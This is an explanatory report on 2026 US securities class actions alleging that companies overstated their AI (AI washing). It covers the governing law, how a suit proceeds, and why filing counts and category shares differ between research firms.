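# US securities class actions over companies' AI claims in 2026

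## What an AI-washing class action is and how it proceeds

A securities class action is a lawsuit in which one investor, or a small group, sues a company on behalf of everyone who bought its shares during a set period. The investors typically allege that executives misled the market, that this kept the share price too high, and that buyers lost money once the truth came out. A growing number of these suits in the United States concern artificial intelligence. The midyear edition of Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026, one fewer than in all of 2025. The count draws on a database that the consulting firm sponsors with Stanford Law School.

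Many of these suits accuse companies of AI washing, which means overstating what their AI can do, how much they use it, or what it has earned them. Courts test these accusations under rules that Congress wrote in 1933, 1934 and 1995, and the process can take years.

### Where the term came from and what it covers

Sources disagree about who coined the term "AI washing". CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, notes that commentators have credited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. An encyclopedia entry titled *AI washing* credits the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, with the first definition, in 2019. Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, used the phrase before either, in a July press release that compared it to greenwashing and complained that software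 vendors were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". Gartner was worried about confusion among software buyers, not about shareholders.

Two years later, the phrase was being applied to companies raising money. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) described Engineer.ai, a start-up that had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas made the apps. The phrase reached securities law in December 2023, when Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned public companies against exaggerating their use of AI. The law firm Jones Day summarized the warning in *SEC Chair Warns Against "AI Washing"* (2023). In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024), a speech at Yale, Gensler said that AI washing "may violate the securities laws". AI washing is not itself a legal claim, so investors who sue over it have to do so under general anti-fraud provisions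 that are decades older than the phrase.

The vagueness of "AI" hurts investors' cases. Gartner reserved the word for systems that change their behavior without explicit programming, but Axios pointed out that people also use it for 1970s-style expert systems, which are large sets of hand-written rules. A company that sells such a rule set as "AI" has exaggerated under Gartner's definition but not under the broader one. Investors have a stronger case when executives said something checkable, such as that no human is involved in the work.

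AI-washing suits are also only part of a wider group of AI-related suits. Cornerstone Research counts a suit as AI-related if the company develops AI models, makes products for AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business, and the allegations relate to AI or to undisclosed risks from using it. This definition covers a suit in which investors say a cloud company hid its dependence on one data-center supplier. It can also cover the reverse of AI washing, in which a company allegedly hides its use of AI. In a suit that CRA includes in its own AI-related group, investors allege that the health company CVS concealed its use of AI to deny coverage for care. News coverage tends to blur the distinction between the two groups. Insurance Journal (2025), for example, attributed the rise in AI-related suits in early 2025 to accusations of AI washing.

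Estimates of the share of AI-related suits that allege AI washing depend on who classifies them. CRA found the allegation in 37 of 87 suits filed between 2021 and March 2026 (43%). Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, a study for the consulting firm Secretariat, found it in 33 of 51 suits filed from 2020 through 2025 (65%). The periods and samples differ, but different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Shah and colleagues count false claims that AI drove revenue or growth as AI washing. CRA puts such claims in a separate category for misleading statements about demand for AI products and the revenue they generate, and limits AI washing to exaggerated capabilities and hidden reliance on humans or outside suppliers.

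### What investors have to show

Most of these suits rest on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the SEC and private investors enforce through the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It reaches almost anything a company tells the market, including press releases, earnings calls and interviews. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) the Supreme Court set out what a private plaintiff has to show:

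- A material false or misleading statement. The defendant said something untrue, or left out a fact and so made its other words misleading. "Material" means that a reasonable investor would have thought it important. Pure silence does not count.
- Scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in the lower courts' reading, recklessness about the truth.
- A connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Someone who already owned the shares and merely held on to them has no claim.
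- Reliance on the statement.
- Economic loss.
- Loss causation, which is a link between the misstatement and that loss. If the shares fell because the whole market fell, the investor has lost money but cannot recover it here.

Much of the difficulty in an AI case lies in proving scienter. A chief executive who repeats what her engineers told her, and honestly believes it, has not committed fraud under Section 10(b) even if the product doesn't work. The plaintiffs must show that she knew the claim was false, or that the warning signs were so obvious that she was reckless to ignore them.

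Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is narrower but much easier for plaintiffs to use. It applies only to a registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling new securities to the public, as in an initial public offering. Investors who bought those securities must show that the document contained a material misstatement or omission. They do not have to show scienter, and they usually do not have to show reliance. Defendants bear the burden on causation and can reduce or avoid damages by proving that something else caused the loss. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

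However, a Section 11 plaintiff must trace the securities they bought to the specific registration statement they are challenging, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). A claim can fail on tracing before a court considers whether the statement was accurate. According to Cornerstone Research, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of a claim against Barclays in March 2026 because the investors had received their securities through a reverse split, in which an issuer swaps existing securities for a smaller number of new ones. The registration statement they were suing over did not cover that exchange.

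Most plaintiffs sue under Section 10(b), the harder route. Of the 87 suits that CRA studied, 84 include a Section 10(b) claim and 22 include a Section 11 claim, and most of those 22 include both. All 15 of the AI-related suits that Cornerstone Research counted in the first half of 2026 invoke Section 10(b), and only one adds Section 11. So in nearly every AI suit filed in that half-year, the plaintiffs must prove the defendants' state of mind to win.

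### Why investors sue as a class

It makes little sense for an investor who lost a few thousand dollars to pay for years of litigation and a team of economists. Federal procedure therefore lets one plaintiff sue on behalf of many if the questions they share outweigh those specific to each investor.

If every investor had to prove reliance individually, for example by showing that they read the press release or listened to the earnings call, the case could not proceed as a class action. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). It reasoned that the share price in an efficient market reflects all important public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at the market price relies indirectly on the false statement. Courts presume reliance when the plaintiffs show that the statement was public and material, that the shares traded in an efficient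 market, and that the plaintiffs bought after the statement and before the truth emerged. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the statement never affected the price.

This is one reason these class actions target listed companies. Engineer.ai may have misled its backers, but its shares had no public market price for a false claim to distort. Thinly traded companies fall in between, because plaintiffs usually prove market efficiency with evidence of trading volume, analyst coverage and quick price reactions to news, and a very small company may have little of any of these.

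### What the 1995 Act demands

By the 1990s many in Congress thought that securities class actions were being used to extract money from companies that had done nothing wrong. Weil, a law firm that defends such cases, lists the perceived abuses in *Securities Fraud Class Action Litigation*: plaintiffs filed vague complaints with little factual basis, then made expensive demands for documents in the hope of finding evidence, and companies felt pressure to settle even weak claims because a loss at trial could be ruinous. Congress responded in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (*Public Law 104–67*).

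The Act raised the standard for the complaint, the document that sets out the plaintiffs' case, in Section 10(b) suits. Plaintiffs must identify each statement they call misleading and explain why it was misleading. If an allegation rests on information and belief rather than personal knowledge, they must give the facts behind that belief. For each defendant, they must also plead specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a judge must compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones and find it at least as compelling. These requirements do not apply to Section 11 claims, although some courts ask for similar detail when a Section 11 complaint essentially alleges fraud.

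While the judge considers whether to dismiss the case, the Act also halts discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Lometti and Lorant's *Selecting a Lead Plaintiff*, a guide from a law firm that represents investors, says the halt is meant to protect companies from "fishing expeditions". With narrow exceptions, such as the need to preserve evidence, plaintiffs must describe what executives knew before they can see any internal emails.

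This is the main point of dispute in the long argument over the Act. Defense lawyers see a filter that spares honest companies costly litigation. Investors' lawyers answer that the best evidence of fraud is inside the company, so a judge who dismisses a complaint for lack of detail may be dismissing a true claim. Both can be right about different cases. Dismissals therefore need careful interpretation, because a judge who finds that a complaint lacks detail has not found that the company told the truth.

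### One suit from start to finish

Pellworth, a hypothetical company, sells software to freight firms. In March 2025 its chief executive tells analysts that Pellworth's AI reads shipping invoices without human involvement and accounts for most new sales, and the shares climb. In January 2026 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, publishes interviews with contract workers who say they enter most of the invoices by hand. The shares lose a third of their value that day.

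Plaintiffs will call the short seller's report a corrective disclosure, meaning news that revealed the truth and brought the share price down. Pellworth will say that the report's author had a motive to exaggerate, and that argument has some merit. Cornerstone Research notes that in June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, a well-known short seller, of securities fraud for using his public commentary to manipulate share prices. But short sellers also expose real frauds, and on the day the price falls, nobody outside the company can be sure whether this report exposes a fraud or exaggerates.

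Within days or weeks, a law firm files the first complaint on behalf of an investor. The complaint sets a class period, which here runs from the chief executive's remarks in March to the report in January. Class periods in AI-related suits typically last about a year, according to CRA. The statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78u4* requires the investor to file a sworn certification with the complaint, promising among other things to take no payment beyond a proportionate share of any recovery.

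The Pellworth suit enters the filing counts at this point. Cornerstone Research gives each case one record, which it ties to the first complaint it can identify, and folds in later complaints that make the same allegations against the same defendants. No court has examined the allegations by then, and Pellworth has not answered them. The case stays in the 2026 total even if the judge later dismisses it, so filing counts don't show how often investors' accusations were right.

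Under the 1995 Act, the first investor to sue has 20 days to publish a notice of the suit, and any member of the proposed class then has 60 days to ask the judge to be made lead plaintiff. Judges presume that the applicant with the largest financial interest should have the role, unless another class member proves that the applicant would represent the class badly. *Commencing a Securities Class Action*, a practice guide, says the aim is to remove the advantage of filing first. The lead plaintiff chooses the lawyers, subject to the judge's approval. Congress hoped that pension funds and other institutions would supervise those lawyers, but an early SEC study found that institutions had not become active in many cases and that plaintiffs' law firms generally remained in control. Suppose that a pension fund applies in Pellworth's case and wins the role.

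Levine (2026), in *Datavault AI Securities Class Action (DVLT)*, reported that investors had filed two proposed class actions against Datavault AI in Pennsylvania and that six applicants had asked on October 5 to lead them. As of fall 2026, no judge had certified a class. The complaints propose different class periods, one ending in October 2025 and the other in August 2026. The investors allege that Datavault overstated the value of its partnerships and the trading on its data platform, so the "AI" in the company's name does not establish that this is an AI-washing case.

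The pension fund's lawyers in the Pellworth case now write an amended complaint, which matters far more than the first. They may have months to work on it. They hire investigators, track down former employees and comb through old earnings calls, because the 1995 Act has left them no other way to learn what the chief executive knew. An amended complaint can add claims, drop them or change the theory of the case, so datasets may describe the same suit differently. Cornerstone Research classifies a suit's legal claims by its first complaint, while CRA reads the most recent one. A complaint can also be amended more than once. In a suit against the online lender Upstart that dates from 2022, CRA reviewed a complaint from September 2025.

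Pellworth then files a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case because the complaint is legally insufficient even if every fact alleged in it is true. It might argue that "industry-leading AI" is mere salesmanship and that nothing in the complaint shows the chief executive knew about the typists. The judge may dismiss the whole case or only some of the claims, and often lets the plaintiffs try again with more detail. If the judge denies the motion, newspapers may correctly report that investors have won a ruling, but the judge has still only assumed that the alleged facts are true.

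Discovery opens at this point, and the plaintiffs can obtain Pellworth's emails, contractor invoices and engineers' error reports. The case now becomes expensive for Pellworth, and if the typists are real, these records could help prove the plaintiffs' claims.

The plaintiffs also ask the judge to certify the class. Until the judge does so, the suit is only a *proposed* class action. The dispute over certification is largely about economics, including whether the market for the shares was efficient and whether the plaintiffs can use one method to measure everyone's damages. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the certification of a class of Boeing investors because their expert had listed possible methods without saying how he would calculate how much the share price was inflated on any given day. Cornerstone Research's account of the ruling suggests trouble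 for some AI cases. Pellworth's investors, for example, would have to explain how to separate what the "no human involvement" claim added to the share price from what general enthusiasm for AI shares added.

Many suits settle before any filing on class certification. CRA's *Securities Flash* (2026), a quarterly bulletin on securities class actions of all kinds, reports that 79 suits from the past ten years settled during 2025, and that only 36 of them had reached such a filing. Of the 526 suits from that decade that were still active, 32 had a certified class.

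If the Pellworth case survives, it will most likely end in a settlement. The judge has to approve the settlement as fair to the class, and the company will normally deny wrongdoing as part of the deal, so even a large payment wouldn't establish whether there was fraud. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* for the full year 2025 reports that, of federal suits since 1997 other than merger cases, 46% settled, 45% were dismissed and 8% were still running. Only 22, or 0.4%, reached trial.

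Juries returned three verdicts in the first half of 2026, an unusual number, but none concerned a company's AI. One jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter. Other juries cleared Exxon, in a suit dating from 2016, and an investment firm and two executives whom investors in the vaccine maker Vaxart had accused of a pump-and-dump scheme.

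## Filing counts and whether 2026 is a record

Claims that 2026 is a record year for AI suits come largely from two counts that economic consulting firms published in July. Cornerstone Research counted 15 suits in the first half of the year, one fewer than its total for all of 2025. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counts 18 over the same period, one more than NERA's total for all of 2025.

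Law firms that defend companies have called these figures a record. Alston & Bird's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a July 23 advisory, describes a "record-breaking" number of suits with AI-related allegations, but its figure of 18 comes from NERA. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026), an August article by lawyers at the same firm, reports more AI-related filings "than ever before" and also relies on NERA, so neither publication adds an independent count. NERA itself calls the first-half figure only a five-year high.

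### The yearly counts

| Source | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 (January–June) |
| CRA | – | 14 | 13 | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 (January–March) |
| NERA | – | – | – | – | – | 17 | 18 (January–June) |
| Shah and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | 16 | – |

Shah and colleagues counted 51 suits in all, so the 35 not in the table date from 2020 through 2024. Cornerstone Research counted 57 over the same six years, and CRA counted 80 over only five years.

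AI-related suits more than doubled in 2024 in both of the long series, Cornerstone Research's and CRA's. Cornerstone's current figures show a rise of one suit in 2025, while CRA's show a fall, which leaves 2024 as CRA's peak year. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the consultants' annual reports, says that AI-related filings "continued to rise" in 2025 even as total filings declined.

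### Why the counts differ

Consulting firms report similar totals for securities class actions. For 2025, Cornerstone Research counts 207 in federal and state courts together, and NERA counts 205 in federal courts alone. For the first half of 2026, the figures are 121 and 118. Counts of AI-related suits differ more, because deciding which suits are about AI is harder than finding them. For 2024, Cornerstone counts 15 and CRA counts 23.

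CRA's count is the broadest. Its researchers searched court dockets in Lex Machina, a litigation database, for terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "large language model", then read the complaints they found. They excluded derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and counted class actions that fit at least one of eight categories of AI-related allegation. Two people split the classifying and a third reviewed all of it. CRA concedes that the classification is still somewhat subjective and that its keywords may have missed cases.

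CRA's sample is broad enough to include a suit concerning ON24, which sells a cloud-based "digital experience platform". According to CRA's summary, the complaint quotes the company's description of the platform as backed by AI and machine learning, but the alleged misstatements concern ON24's customers and financial condition, so a stricter count might exclude the case.

Cornerstone Research uses a narrower rule, counting a suit as AI-related only if both the company's business and the allegations involve AI. It treats machine learning and self-driving cars as AI. The count covers only federal suits and leaves out merger suits, in which shareholders challenge a merger without bringing the usual fraud claims.

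Shah and colleagues apply an even stricter standard. They took a list of 53 AI-related suits through June 2025 from Stanford's database, which Cornerstone also uses, and removed seven because the complaints made no AI-specific allegations. Those seven suits were against DouYu, First American Financial, Humana, Match Group, Sema4, SoundHound AI and Zymergen. Adding suits from the second half of 2025 to the remaining 46 brought the total to 51.

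The suit against Sema4, a diagnostics company, is harder to classify. CRA kept it in its count, noting that the plaintiffs describe a company whose stated mission is to use AI for personalized medicine. Two competent teams disagreed on whether that is an allegation about AI or just a description of the defendant.

Cornerstone Research and Shah and colleagues both report 16 suits for 2025, but they can't have counted exactly the same suits. Shah and colleagues must have added five from the second half of that year to get from 46 to 51, while Cornerstone's figures imply only four for the same months.

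CRA reads the latest complaint in each suit, not the first, which could also bias comparisons between years. Lawyers in a suit filed in 2022 have had years to add allegations about AI, and if they did, CRA can count it as an AI-related suit from 2022, whereas a suit filed in March 2026 has had almost no time to change. Amendments can also remove AI allegations, so the net effect is uncertain, but they have probably raised CRA's counts for older years more than for recent ones. That would make a new high harder to see in CRA's data.

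NERA's summary of its figures does not define an AI-related suit, so it is hard to say why NERA counted three more than Cornerstone Research in the same six months. Their counts also differ for suits over pump-and-dump schemes, in which insiders or promoters inflate a share price and then sell. NERA counts 11 of these suits in that period, and Cornerstone counts eight.

A trend is only reliable within one source. Part of the apparent growth from Cornerstone Research's 15 filings for 2024 to NERA's 18 for early 2026 comes from the two firms' different definitions.

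### Record by what measure?

The first half of 2026 almost certainly set a half-year record for AI-related suits. Cornerstone Research counted 15, compared with 12 in the larger half of 2025. No year before 2025 had more than 15 in total, so an earlier half-year could only have tied this count if all of 2024's suits were filed in the same six months. However, the data only go back to 2020, when five such suits were filed.

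At the end of June, Cornerstone Research's 2026 count was one suit short of the 2025 total, so two more would set a full-year record. At least one likely candidate has appeared since. *Innventure Securities Class Action (INV)* (Levine, 2026) describes a suit over a deal for an Innventure subsidiary to cool a 300-megawatt AI data center campus, which investors say fell through. The class period runs to August 13, 2026, so the suit must have been filed after the midyear counts. Cornerstone classed five data-center suits as AI-related in the first half and would probably class this one the same way. The Datavault AI complaints could supply another if their allegations qualify, and one of them has a class period that also ends in August. A full-year record on this count is therefore very likely, though its size is much less certain.

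NERA has already counted more filings in 2026 than in all of 2025. CRA counted seven through the end of March, compared with a record 23 in 2024.

The number of AI-related suits can also rise because plaintiffs are filing more suits of every kind. Measuring AI-related suits as a share of filings corrects for that. The Cornerstone row below divides the number of AI-related suits Cornerstone counted by the number of all federal suits it counted, excluding merger suits. The CRA row gives the percentages CRA published.

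| AI-related share of suits | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 4% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| CRA | 7% | 7% | 4% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In Cornerstone Research's data, the AI-related share of suits is clearly a new high, above even the roughly 11% in the busy first half of 2025. The share has changed little since 2024 in CRA's data, perhaps partly because those data end in March and may miss the months when AI suits were most prominent. CRA counted more AI-related suits than Cornerstone in every full year that both cover, so Cornerstone probably counted no more than CRA's seven in the first quarter. If so, at least eight of Cornerstone's 15 came in the second quarter, when the total number of suits was falling.

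From 2021 to 2025, the number of AI suits grew more slowly than the number of large companies mentioning AI. Milev and Flores report in *AI and Securities Class Action Litigation* that about 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their annual reports in 2025, up from 28% in 2021. That is roughly 380 companies, up from 140. Cornerstone Research's count of suits doubled from 8 to 16 over the same period, so the number of suits per 100 large companies that mention AI fell from nearly six to just over four. This measure is crude because many defendants are too small for the index (the median company in CRA's sample was worth about $4 billion) and a passing mention of AI gives investors little to sue over. But it supports a caution in Law360 that the rise in suits may partly reflect more companies making claims about AI, and that the data don't show how much is due to this and how much to closer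 attention by plaintiffs.

For securities class actions of all kinds, 2026 is a busy year but nowhere near a record. Cornerstone Research counts 121 filings in the first half, compared with 222 in the first half of 2017. Most of that gap comes from merger suits, of which there were 96 in the first half of 2017 and only four in the first half of 2026. Excluding those, there were 126 filings in the 2017 period and 117 in the 2026 period. The highest half-year count without merger suits is 134, from the first half of 2019, and eight half-years since 1997 had more than 117.

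Some law firms have nevertheless used the word "record" for the overall total. Cooley (2026) used the heading "record filings" in an August note, though the paragraph below it correctly describes the 117 as the highest since the first half of 2020. Alston & Bird says that filings are on track for "record numbers" because they could pass the 233 of 2023, and Law360 calls that 233 a record outright. NERA, which supplied the number, correctly calls it a "recent peak". On Cornerstone Research's figures, plaintiffs filed around 400 suits a year in federal court from 2017 through 2019. Even without merger suits, there were 242 in 2019.

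Federal suits that invoke Section 10(b) without adding claims under Sections 11 or 12 of the 1933 Act could set a yearly record in 2026. Cornerstone Research counts 106 of them in the first half. The record is 198, set in 2024, so 93 more in the second half would break it, which is quite achievable. These are the most common kind of securities fraud suit, and most of them have nothing to do with AI.

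The odds of a given company facing a suit have risen less. About 2.2% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq faced one in the first half, excluding merger suits. Cornerstone Research doubles this to 4.4% for the year, which would be the highest rate since 2019, when it was 5.4%.

### The trouble with doubling six months

Several of these claims depend on annualizing, which assumes that the second half of the year will look like the first. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the press release for the midyear report, says that AI-related suits are "on pace to nearly double" the 2025 total. The report gives the annualized number as 30.

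Doubling the first-half count would have greatly overestimated the total for 2025. According to Shah and colleagues, Stanford's list held 53 AI-related suits through June 2025. Cornerstone Research's yearly counts for 2020 through 2024 add up to 41. If nobody has revised the list since, the difference means plaintiffs filed 12 suits in the first half of 2025, which doubles to 24 for the year. The actual total was 16, with only four filed in the second half.

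Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Remain Steady While Size of Filings Increased Substantially* (2025), the press release for that half-year, quotes Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, calling AI part of "the big news" in the trends. New AI suits fell by two-thirds over the following six months, without any obvious warning.

With numbers this small, chance alone can produce large swings. If 16 suits fell at random into the two halves of a year, the split would be at least as uneven as 12 and 4 about 8% of the time. The difference between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 is even weaker evidence of change, because 27 suits divided at random between two periods would split at least as unevenly as 15 and 12 about 70% of the time. The rise from single digits before 2024 to 15 or more a year since then is far too large to attribute to chance.

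The suits also aren't filed independently of each other, because a few law firms bring many of them, and this makes the swings in the count larger. Cornerstone Research reports that two firms, Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter and Pomerantz, filed eight of the 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026. If either firm turned to other cases for a few months, the national count would visibly drop.

A sensible range for Cornerstone's 2026 total is 19 to 30 suits. The total will be 19 if the second half repeats the four suits of late 2025, and 30 if it matches the first half. Either would be a record, but 19 would be a modest rise on 2025, while 30 would nearly double it. Even if all 500 companies in the index now mention AI, 30 suits would mean six per 100 of those companies, slightly above the 2021 rate, and 19 would mean fewer than four.

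CRA counted seven suits in one quarter. That rate would produce 28 in a year, more than CRA's 2024 peak, but CRA says only that 2026 is on pace to match the 21 suits filed in 2025.

Projections for suits of all kinds are based on larger counts and tend to have smaller errors. Doubling Cornerstone Research's first-half total for 2025 would have given 228, and the actual total was 207. For 2024, the same method would have given 222, and the actual total was 226. A mild seasonal pattern contributes to the errors. From 2017 through 2025, excluding merger suits, first halves averaged 115 filings and second halves averaged 105.

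The predicted record of 236 federal suits in 2026 is uncertain because filings slowed during the first half. NERA counted 67 in the first quarter and 51 in the second. To beat the recent peak of 233 in 2023, plaintiffs would have to file at least 116 in the second half, or 58 a quarter. At the second-quarter pace, the year would end at 220, which is more than in 2025 but fewer than in 2023.

### How much of the rise came from AI suits

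Cornerstone Research's total for suits of all kinds rose from 93 in the second half of 2025 to 121 in the first half of 2026. AI-related suits rose from 4 to 15, accounting for 11 of the 28 additional suits, or 39%. Suits unrelated to AI rose from 89 to 106. If AI-related suits had stayed at four, the total would have grown by 18% instead of 30%.

AI was the largest single contributor that Cornerstone identified, but most of the increase came from other sources. Kevin LaCroix, who writes the D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, similarly attributed the increase to "a number of filing trends", as quoted in *Securities Class Actions* (2026), a July post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

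Pump-and-dump suits are the clearest other source of the increase. Cornerstone Research found two in late 2025 and eight in early 2026, nearly all of them against foreign companies. Suits over the effects of US tariffs rose from two to four, and suits over private credit (loans by investment funds rather than banks) rose from one to three. These three groups account for 10 of the 28 additional suits and AI accounts for 11, which leaves seven unexplained. This breakdown is approximate because one suit can belong to more than one group.

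The choice of baseline matters even more than the overlaps. The second half of 2025 was unusually quiet for both AI suits and the total, so comparing against it makes the increases look like surges. Compared with the first half of 2025, the total rose by only seven, from 114 to 121, and AI-related suits accounted for three of those.

AI also accounts for less of the growth in suits against technology companies than Cornerstone Research's press release suggests. These suits rose from nine to 24, an increase the release describes as "primarily fueled by AI-related concerns". But only seven of the 24 were AI-related, according to the midyear report. Even if none of the nine earlier suits had concerned AI, AI-related suits would account for only seven of the 15 additional ones, or just under half.

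Any such sum can establish only how many of the additional suits someone classified as AI-related, not how many were filed because of AI. According to Law360, plaintiffs' lawyers now use software that screens for sharp falls in share prices. When a chip maker or a cloud company misses its forecast and its shares drop by a quarter, a law firm may well sue regardless of what the company had been promising. In 2026 the promise was often about AI, so the suit was counted as AI-related. Some of the 11 additional suits probably would not exist without AI, but others might have been filed anyway over other claims.

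## What the complaints allege

Investors in AI-related suits complain about money more often than about technology. Of the 87 suits CRA reviewed, 67 (77%) accuse the company of misleading investors about demand for its AI products or the income from them, while 37 allege AI washing in CRA's narrow sense.

Much of the commentary gives a different impression. King, Coleman and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, wrote in May that AI washing had "dominated" AI securities litigation for two years, and the D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026) calls it the most common kind of allegation. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The D&O Diary's definition of AI washing includes overstated "opportunities, or prospects", so it covers an inflated sales forecast for an AI product, which CRA would classify under demand.

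### CRA's eight categories

In *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper sorted complaints filed since the start of 2024 into seven groups. CRA adapted these categories and added an eighth, for companies that allegedly hid their use of AI. A complaint can fall into several categories.

| Category | What investors say the company did | Complaints | Also allege AI washing | Also allege demand or income |
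|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand or income | Overstated demand for AI products, results from AI or its ability to sell AI | 67 | 27 | – |
| AI washing | Exaggerated its AI or hid reliance on people or outside suppliers | 37 | – | 27 |
| Limitations or failures | Hid technical problems or delays | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| Risk disclosures | Gave inadequate warnings, or called a risk hypothetical after it had materialized | 24 | 9 | 18 |
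| Research or investment | Overstated its AI spending, team or progress | 19 | 9 | 14 |
| Validation | Misrepresented how it tested its AI, or the results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Costs | Understated what AI would cost | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Undisclosed use | Hid its use of AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest category is the most loosely defined and includes quite different accusations. One company is accused of saying customers were lining up for its AI software, another of crediting AI with sales that came from advertising, and a third of promising more computing power than it could supply. CRA doesn't say how many of the 67 complaints make each accusation.

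DLA Piper also says that some complaints focus on the technology, but many allege that AI was not driving revenue or demand as the company had claimed. The firm, whose article advises companies, suspects that some suits are "attacks on business strategy disguised as claims under the federal securities laws". That may be a fair description when investors simply dislike a company's bet on AI, but it is less fair when a company allegedly misstated where its sales came from, because that is a factual claim that can be checked against its records.

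CRA's two classifiers divided the suits between them, so CRA has no measure of how often two careful readers would independently classify a suit the same way. A difference of a few complaints, such as the one between limitations (25) and risk disclosures (24), is therefore not meaningful. The gap between 67 and 37 is much too large to come from a few doubtful classifications.

### Which allegations appear together

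The 87 complaints have 186 labels, or slightly more than two each. The most common pair is AI washing with demand or income, which appear together in 27 complaints. Demand or income allegations appear in 73% of the complaints that allege AI washing and 80% of those that don't, so the overlap doesn't show that the two are closely linked. Because demand or income allegations are so common, the 18 complaints that combine them with risk disclosures are also unremarkable.

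About half of the AI-washing complaints (19 of 37) also allege hidden limitations or failures, compared with 12% of the others (6 of 50). Often both allegations concern the same facts, with one about what the company claimed and the other about what it hid. In the suit against Opendoor, which used an algorithm to price houses, investors allege that the company falsely said the algorithm needed no human intervention and hid the algorithm's failure to adapt when the housing market changed in 2022.

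Lawyers have good reason to plead both versions, because they draft the complaint before discovery, can't know which theory a judge will accept, and can add a theory with little extra work. A complaint with four theories may therefore rest on a single disputed statement. CRA warns that when some allegations derive from a central one, a ruling that the central statement is not actionable can affect the rest of the case.

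CRA considers 50 of the suits, 57% of the sample, AI-related but not AI washing. Forty of these allege misstatements about demand or income, and the other ten do not.

### Why one study finds 43% and another 65%

Shah and colleagues sorted their 51 suits into three overlapping themes: AI washing (33 suits, or 65%), undisclosed risks or limitations (18, or 35%), and algorithm failures (six, or 12%). In the algorithm failure suits, plaintiffs allege that the AI itself worked badly enough to hurt the business and that managers were slow to admit it. One example involves a lending model that allegedly mispriced loans when interest rates rose.

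Much of the gap comes from false claims about how much money a company has made from AI, which only Shah and colleagues count as AI washing. For example, a software company might tell investors that its new AI features raised sales by 20%, when the increase came from price cuts. The features work as advertised, so CRA would put the claim under demand or income. Shah and colleagues cite DLA Piper's article for their definition, although DLA Piper, like CRA, puts such claims in a separate category.

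CRA's figures show roughly how much the definition matters. If every demand or income allegation counted as AI washing, CRA's total would rise from 37 complaints (43% of the sample) to 77 (89%). Shah and colleagues' definition covers only some of those allegations, because it includes claims about what AI has already earned but not forecasts of demand. Their definition should therefore produce a share between 43% and 89%, and their figure of 65% is within that range.

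The shares also differ partly because the studies used different samples. They found similar numbers of AI-washing suits, but CRA counted 37 out of 87 and Shah and colleagues 33 out of 51. CRA's wider search brought in more suits in which AI plays a minor part. Shah and colleagues removed seven suits from Stanford's list because they found no AI washing in them. If they had kept those suits, their share would have been 57%. Neither study publishes its labels for individual suits, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the sample.

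Shah and colleagues also seem to have classified complaints differently from CRA. They assigned 57 labels to 51 suits, so at least 45 suits have only one. They probably recorded the main accusation in most cases, while CRA recorded every accusation it found. This difference affects the smaller categories most. A suit over exaggerated AI claims that also alleges hidden defects would count in two categories for CRA but perhaps only one, AI washing, for Shah and colleagues.

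### Suits that fit more than one category

Experts also disagree about the central point of individual suits. DLA Piper lists the case against Skyworks, a supplier of smartphone chips, as AI washing because the company allegedly exaggerated its ability to profit from AI-driven iPhone upgrades. CRA uses the case as an example of a demand allegation, though it allows several labels per case and may have marked this one as AI washing too.

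In *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes*, the plaintiffs' lawyers Shikowitz, McCall and Massa (2026) instead divide the suits into four themes: overstated capabilities, unrealistic timelines for making money from AI, old technology rebranded as AI, and sudden pivots to AI by companies in other businesses. They apply the term "AI washing" only to the first. Their examples of rebranding and pivots are the suits against Oddity Tech and Innodata, both of which DLA Piper treats as AI washing. They give no counts, so readers can't tell from the article which theme is most common.

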